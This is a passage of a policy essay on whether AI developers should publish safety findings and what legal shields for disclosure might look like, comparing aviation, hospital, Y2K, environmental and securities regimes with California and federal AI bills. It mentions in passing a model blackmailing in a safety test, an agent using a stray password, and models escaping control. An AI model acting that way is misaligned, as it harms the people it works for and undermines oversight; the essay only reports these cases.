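Anthropic's customers didn't visibly punish it for the blackmail test. The company said its annualized revenue, which projects a year's sales from recent ones, rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August. It released Claude Opus 4 and the model's alarming system card midway through that period.

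This is weak evidence that publishing is harmless, and weaker evidence that it helps. Businesses were buying Claude largely because it wrote good code, and demand for other developers' AI was growing quickly too. Nobody can tell from the total whether revenue would have risen to $6 billion without the headlines, or to only $4 billion if customers hadn't trusted the company to report its failures. A better test would show similar business customers the same product with and without an unfavorable safety finding, and compare how many in each group signed a contract.

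Few recent experiments on AI and trust have tested how people judge a company that admits a risk. In 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments on people who admit to using AI in their work, such as a professor who uses it for grading. Participants trusted them less than people who made no such admission, but trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the use of AI. If customers react to developers in the same way, a developer loses some trust by publishing a failure, loses more if a journalist reports it first, and loses none if the failure never becomes public.

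### The charge that warnings are marketing

Some critics think developers publish frightening findings out of self-interest. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-writing model, and said it was withholding the full version because it was worried about misuse. Several researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November, after saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that would suit it.

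The charge that risk warnings are a form of marketing deserves to be taken seriously, because customers who read that a model is dangerously capable also learn that it is capable. A company that says its model can find flaws in almost any software is describing a product that many security teams would like to buy. Warnings about the distant future also do a company little harm, since they rarely identify a fault in anything it sells today, and they can make its work seem more important than its competitors' work.

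Merely suspecting that a disclosure is meant to persuade can reduce the benefit of disclosing a risk. Lee (2016), in *Weathering the crisis*, found that a company's disclosure of its own crisis was effective when readers weren't explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. Critics who call a system card an advertisement do roughly what the opposing lawyer did in Dolnik and colleagues' experiment, and customers who believe them may give the developer little credit for publishing.

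But a finding can be true even if the company had a motive to publish it, and the charge fits some findings much better than others. It fits a high score on a hacking test. It only partly fits the blackmail result, because a model that can devise a threat may seem clever, but a bank wouldn't want an assistant that threatens its staff. It hardly fits the finding that Dana's chatbot gave dangerous advice in 8% of long conversations, or OpenAI's admission that its safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. Both describe an ordinary product working badly, and the Raines' lawyers quoted OpenAI's admission within weeks.

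A warning about a model's dangers may help sell it by making it look powerful, so it is useful to check for this before crediting the developer with honesty. A customer can learn more from whether the developer also publishes failures that make the product look unreliable, and does so with the same detail and prominence.

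## Disclosure protected by law or made in confidence

The stray-password calculation assumed that a plaintiff can use anything a developer publishes or she finds in its files. Legislatures and courts have sometimes limited such use so that people would report dangers more freely. The table compares seven American arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who receives the information | What it shields | What it leaves exposed |
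|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (1976) | NASA, which publishes findings without names | The person who reports, from most aviation penalties | Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations |
| Bar on accident board reports | The public | The board's conclusions, in damages suits | The facts its investigators collected |
| Patient Safety Act (2005) | Patient safety organizations on a federal list | Analysis prepared for them, in most proceedings | Medical records and records kept for other purposes |
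| Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act (1998) | Customers, suppliers and the public | Statements about a company's readiness | Liability for the computer failures themselves |
| State environmental audit privileges (from 1993) | Often nobody outside the company | The audit report | Records the law requires, and usually violations left unfixed |
| EPA audit policy (1995) | The Environmental Protection Agency | The company, from the punitive part of a fine | Serious harm, repeat violations and private lawsuits |
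| Securities safe harbor (1995) | Investors | Forecasts and plans, in private securities suits | Present facts, initial public offerings and actions by the SEC |

### Reports to NASA

In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into the mountains of northern Virginia, killing 92 people. The following spring, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began asking pilots and controllers to report safety problems, but few wanted to confess to the agency that could punish them. According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), they also believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had given it for an earlier study of near collisions. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports in 1976.

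The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how the system works now. Suppose a pilot accidentally flies at the wrong altitude and sends NASA a report. NASA staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, they refer it to the authorities with the pilot's name. If it doesn't, they send back the strip of the form with the pilot's name on it as a dated receipt and delete identifying details from the rest. The FAA may still learn of the mistake from air traffic control and record a violation. But the pilot can use the receipt to avoid a fine or suspension if the mistake was inadvertent, didn't reveal incompetence, and was the pilot's first recorded violation in five years. The pilot must normally have sent the report within ten days.

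The system's designers planned for 2,000 reports a year and soon received more than 5,000. It now receives over 10,000 a month, according to its NASA newsletter, *CALLBACK*. Some of that growth must come from heavier air traffic and easier filing. In 1979, according to Eisenbraun, warnings based on the reports prompted a major airport to resurface a slippery runway and led to corrections of out-of-date charts.

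However, immunity also kept the FAA from penalizing some pilots. In 1979 Langhorne Bond, who ran the agency, told Congress that it had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but that immunity had blocked another 116, which would be about a quarter of the total. Representative John Burton replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA hadn't checked with NASA within the 45 days allowed. Bond also complained that an airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. This is an obvious way to abuse a safe harbor, a rule that shields people who meet its conditions, but the pilots could do it only by telling NASA what had happened, so the public still benefited.

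Bond wanted to end the immunity, but pilots' groups warned that reporting would suffer, so they compromised. Instead of protecting everyone involved in an incident, a report would now protect only the person who filed it, and only if that person had a clean record. The number of reports NASA receives today suggests that the broader immunity wasn't essential. It doesn't show whether people would have kept reporting without anonymity, because the compromise kept reports anonymous.

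A frontier developer would be hard to keep anonymous. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, and anyone who had followed the news would recognize OpenAI in an anonymous report of the attack on Hugging Face. The system might work better for the thousands of businesses that use AI agents. It might also suit individual engineers, though the FAA's promise covers only its own enforcement and doesn't stop a private plaintiff from suing.

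### Accident investigators, hospitals and the Year 2000

The U.S. Code bars any part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report from a damages suit over the accident. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 835.2 Definitions* (2011) defines the barred report as the one containing the Board's determinations, such as the probable cause, so plaintiffs can still use the investigators' separate factual report. They need their own expert to say what caused the crash, and the expert can't simply adopt the Board's conclusion. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which a judge struck both the Board's report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it.

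If AI incidents were treated similarly, Dana's lawyer could use the conversation logs and test results, but not an official finding that the developer's training caused the bad advice. Dana would lose an easy way to prove causation but little of the underlying evidence. It is unclear whether barring official findings from lawsuits makes airlines and manufacturers more candid with investigators, since they have other reasons to cooperate.

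Congress gave hospitals broader protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organization, which studies errors from many hospitals. The analysis is then generally privileged, but the patient's medical record and anything the hospital keeps separately for another purpose are not.

In 2019 the inspector general of the US health department reported that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and that nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable. This is evidence that hospitals will use a protected channel, but not that fewer patients got hurt. Hospitals also can't be sure how far the protection extends. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court ruled in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* that the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act didn't protect incident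 records that state law required a hospital to keep. AI developers would face the same problem if they put documents that SB 53 requires into a voluntary confidential program.

The Year 2000 act is the closest precedent for a system card because it protected statements that companies published. Many older computers stored years as two digits, and businesses needed to know whether their suppliers' systems would fail in January 2000, but the suppliers' lawyers advised them to say little. Congress therefore provided that if a company labeled a written statement as a readiness disclosure, an opponent in a civil suit generally couldn't use the statement to prove that its contents were true. A company was generally liable for a false statement only if it knew the statement was false, meant to deceive, or was reckless. The act didn't excuse a company whose product then failed, and investors could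 still bring securities claims over statements in SEC filings.

If Congress passed the same rule for system cards, Dana couldn't use the card to prove that the model gives dangerous advice. Congress would have to decide whether she could still use it to prove that the developer knew of the danger.

Computers caused few serious problems in January 2000, but the act may have contributed little to this, because companies had spent years and a great deal of money on repairs. Disclosure was also easier to encourage than it would be for AI, because everyone knew the date of the danger, most companies were both suppliers and customers, and the protection was temporary.

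### Environmental audits

Environmental law offers better evidence because regulators kept records of who disclosed which violations. Oregon passed the first state audit privilege in 1993, and more than 20 states eventually adopted some form of protection. Under a typical law, a factory can inspect itself for violations and keep the report out of court if it fixes what it finds. Some states also waive penalties for violations that a company reports.

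The EPA opposed secrecy and offered lower fines instead. Under its audit policy, a company that finds a violation through its own audit, discloses it within 21 days and promptly corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the penalty. The company may still have to give up whatever it saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes violations that cause serious harm, and it doesn't stop neighbors from suing.

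In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the policy if they had immunity from prosecution for those violations, and also if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. Both protection and the threat of getting caught therefore seem to encourage candor. The study doesn't show that a privilege, which only keeps a document out of court, would work as well as immunity from penalties.

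*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, compares violations that companies reported to the EPA with those the agency found itself. The reported violations were typically less serious, and many concerned paperwork. Companies may have fixed their serious problems without reporting them, or they may not have had many. The pattern is also consistent with companies reporting small violations to look cooperative.

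In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found a more favorable pattern, in which regulators turned their attention elsewhere after facilities disclosed violations, and the facilities then improved their compliance and environmental performance. Disclosing even minor violations may therefore be a sign that a company is trying to comply. However, the study can't fully rule out that the companies that chose to disclose were already planning to improve.

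An AI regulator would find disclosures harder to check than the EPA does. The EPA knows what a permit allows and can measure what comes out of a pipe. If a developer reported in confidence that an agent had used a stray password, the regulator would have no independent count of how often agents do this and wouldn't know whether the developer had reported its worst case or its mildest.

### Forecasts to investors

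The securities safe harbor protects a company from private securities suits over a forecast or plan that turns out wrong. The company has to label the statement as forward-looking and give meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Without such warnings, the investor still has to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

In a 2001 study of more than 500 technology and drug companies, Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson reported that the companies issued more forecasts in the year after the safe harbor became law. This is decent evidence that a narrow protection can increase disclosure, although share prices were also booming and executives had good news to forecast.

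The safe harbor would protect little in a system card. It might cover a statement that the developer plans to reduce dangerous advice in its next model, as a plan for a product, but it doesn't cover the finding that the current model fails 8% of the time, which is a present fact. The law also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so it didn't protect the forecasts in Anthropic's registration statement. Anthropic can use the safe harbor for later reports to shareholders, but not against Dana, whose claim doesn't involve securities.

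### The self-critical analysis privilege

Judges can sometimes create a privilege without a statute. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), the administrator of a dead patient's estate asked for the minutes of meetings at which hospital staff had reviewed the patient's care. A federal judge in Washington refused to order their release. He reasoned that doctors wouldn't criticize one another honestly if a plaintiff could read the minutes, and that patients would suffer. Other judges extended the idea to companies' reviews of their own hiring practices, and lawyers came to call it the self-critical analysis privilege.

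An AI developer could make the same argument about a meeting at which engineers discuss why a model gave someone dangerous advice, but it would probably lose. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a seaman wanted the minutes of a ship's safety committee. The federal appeals court for the western states said that a company claiming the privilege must show, among other things, that disclosure would stop people from producing this kind of information and that it had kept the document confidential. The court ordered the company to hand over routine safety reviews from before the accident, because companies have many other reasons to do such reviews, including avoiding lawsuits. The same court said in 2000 that it had never recognized the privilege. Many other courts have rejected it or limited it to a few kinds of document.

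A developer based in California would do no better in state court. A California appeals court held in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996) that the state's judges can't create new privileges, because the Evidence Code leaves that to legislators. Even a generous version of the privilege wouldn't protect a published system card, since it isn't confidential. The developer can still protect its lawyers' advice and documents prepared for litigation, but sending an engineer's test results to a lawyer doesn't make the results privileged.

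### What California's SB 813 kept

Legislators considered a much stronger protection for AI developers in California's SB 813. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the successive drafts. Private bodies approved by the Attorney General would have certified AI models. An early draft made certification an affirmative defense in suits over injury or property damage, so Dana's developer could have defended itself by proving that its model was certified when she was injured. A later draft replaced this with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Dana could then have won only with enough evidence to overcome the presumption.

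Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026, without either protection. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets up a voluntary system of designated auditors. Its only sentence about lawsuits over harm from AI makes the fact that an audit took place under one of the law's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action." Dana's jury could hear about the audit and decide how much weight to give it.

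Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says the exact meaning of the sentence is unclear but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. That is a fair reading, though the developer probably gains little, because an independent safety audit would usually be relevant to whether a company took reasonable care even without the statute. The sentence mainly makes it harder for a plaintiff to argue that the jury shouldn't hear about the audit.

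An audit can also help the plaintiff. A companion law, AB 1405, requires audit reports to describe how the company remedied any deficiencies and whether it followed its own safety standards, and auditors must keep the reports for at least ten years. SB 813 doesn't make those reports confidential or inadmissible. If an auditor told Dana's developer in April that its tests of long conversations were inadequate, and it released the model unchanged in May, her lawyer would want to use the report to show that the developer had been warned. A developer deciding whether to buy a voluntary audit has to weigh that risk against the modest benefit of telling a jury it was audited.

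The sentence may not matter for a while, because the state still has to set its criteria for designating auditors. The law takes effect in January, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, but Newsom gave the state until May 1, 2027 to set the criteria. He also asked for expert advice on expanding incident reports to cover models that escape control, which would mean developers report many more events to the state in confidence.

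### Other bargains offered to AI developers

Two bills would have given developers immunity in return for publishing risk information. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the federal one, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), in June 2025. Its immunity covers errors by AI products that licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use to serve clients. To qualify, the developer must publish a model card and the instructions that shape the model's behavior, and tell professionals about the model's known failures. The developer can redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. The immunity doesn't cover recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud.

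The bill sensibly gives a developer 30 days to update its documents after it discovers a new and material way in which the product fails. If it misses that deadline, it loses its immunity for later harm that the missing update causes. The bill wouldn't apply to Dana's actual case, because she consulted the chatbot herself. But suppose her pharmacist had used the model instead, and the developer had found the 8% failure rate on May 1. If the developer still hadn't told anyone when the pharmacist relied on the model in mid-June, Dana could argue that the silence caused her injury. If it had published on time, she couldn't sue the developer for negligence, but she could use the published warning against a pharmacist who had ignored it.

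*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, from Sen. Lummis's office, argues that existing law exposes developers to liability even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly. That is true, but a doctor can't always detect a mistake that the developer could have prevented, and immunity for developers would leave the doctor or the patient to pay for it.

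The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) would have protected developers from liability when a model killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or did at least $1 billion of property damage, in certain ways. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it, and publish a report with each model. The protection would not have covered harm the developer caused intentionally or recklessly.

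The bill is a poor bargain for the public. The developer writes its own protocol, needs to publish only a high-level summary of its testing and safeguards, and may redact proprietary information. In return, victims of a careless developer lose their claims in the cases where they have suffered most. The bill would make catastrophes easier to insure, but mostly by moving the loss from the developer to the victims. OpenAI backed it, but experts told Fortune (2026) that it was markedly weak and unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a rival bill that combined publication and incident reporting with liability for serious harm to children.

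A third proposal is to collect incident reports in a confidential pool that insurers can use. A possible legal basis is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which keeps the incident reports it requires, and documents created solely to prepare them, out of evidence and discovery. Litigants can still obtain a company's ordinary logs and emails. An AI pool with the same rule could collect data on the number and cost of incidents, which underwriters can't find in system cards.

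If the pool were anonymous, insurers could estimate the average loss better and charge less for uncertainty. But they still couldn't tell low-risk Alder from high-risk Birch in the earlier example, so adverse selection would remain. Keeping names in the pool would solve that problem, but Birch would be reluctant to join.

### Candor and lost evidence

Supporters of protection argue that people report more when a report can't hurt them, and the aviation and environmental evidence mostly supports this. The evidence that people report the most important things is weaker. The strongest objection is that victims lose evidence, and how much they lose varies greatly with the kind of protection.

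In the stray-password example, a plaintiff again wins $20 million on average without the test result and $40 million with it, and publishing costs the developer $3 million in reputation. The table assumes a plaintiff has an even chance of finding the test records if the developer withholds the result, reports it in confidence, or publishes it in a document she can't use. It also assumes a court won't punish the developer for hiding a result it gave to a regulator.

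| What the developer does | Expected cost to the developer | Expected payment to victims |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds the result, with no protection | $6 million | $6 million |
| Publishes, with no protection | $7 million | $4 million |
| Reports in confidence to a regulator | $3 million | $3 million |
| Publishes, and plaintiffs can't use the document | $6 million | $3 million |
| Publishes, and receives immunity | $3 million | Nothing |

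If a published document can't be used in court, publishing it leaves the developer no better off than withholding it, and worse off if it shows plaintiffs which records to request. A confidential report to a regulator carries much less risk, so companies are more willing to make one. But a company that would otherwise have published might then tell only the regulator, and its customers would never learn to lock their passwords away. Legislators could prevent this by protecting the detailed report only if the company also gives customers a plain warning.

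The other objection is that companies may hide damaging facts by recording them only in protected documents. Engineers could record a test only in a file marked for the confidential program, and the company could then refuse to hand it over. The Patient Safety Act limits this because it does not protect original records, and the cyber incident law protects only documents created for the report. An AI law would need a similar rule for test results, logs and the messages in which managers decided what to do about them. That rule would make the law less reassuring to developers, since those are the records they most fear a jury will see.
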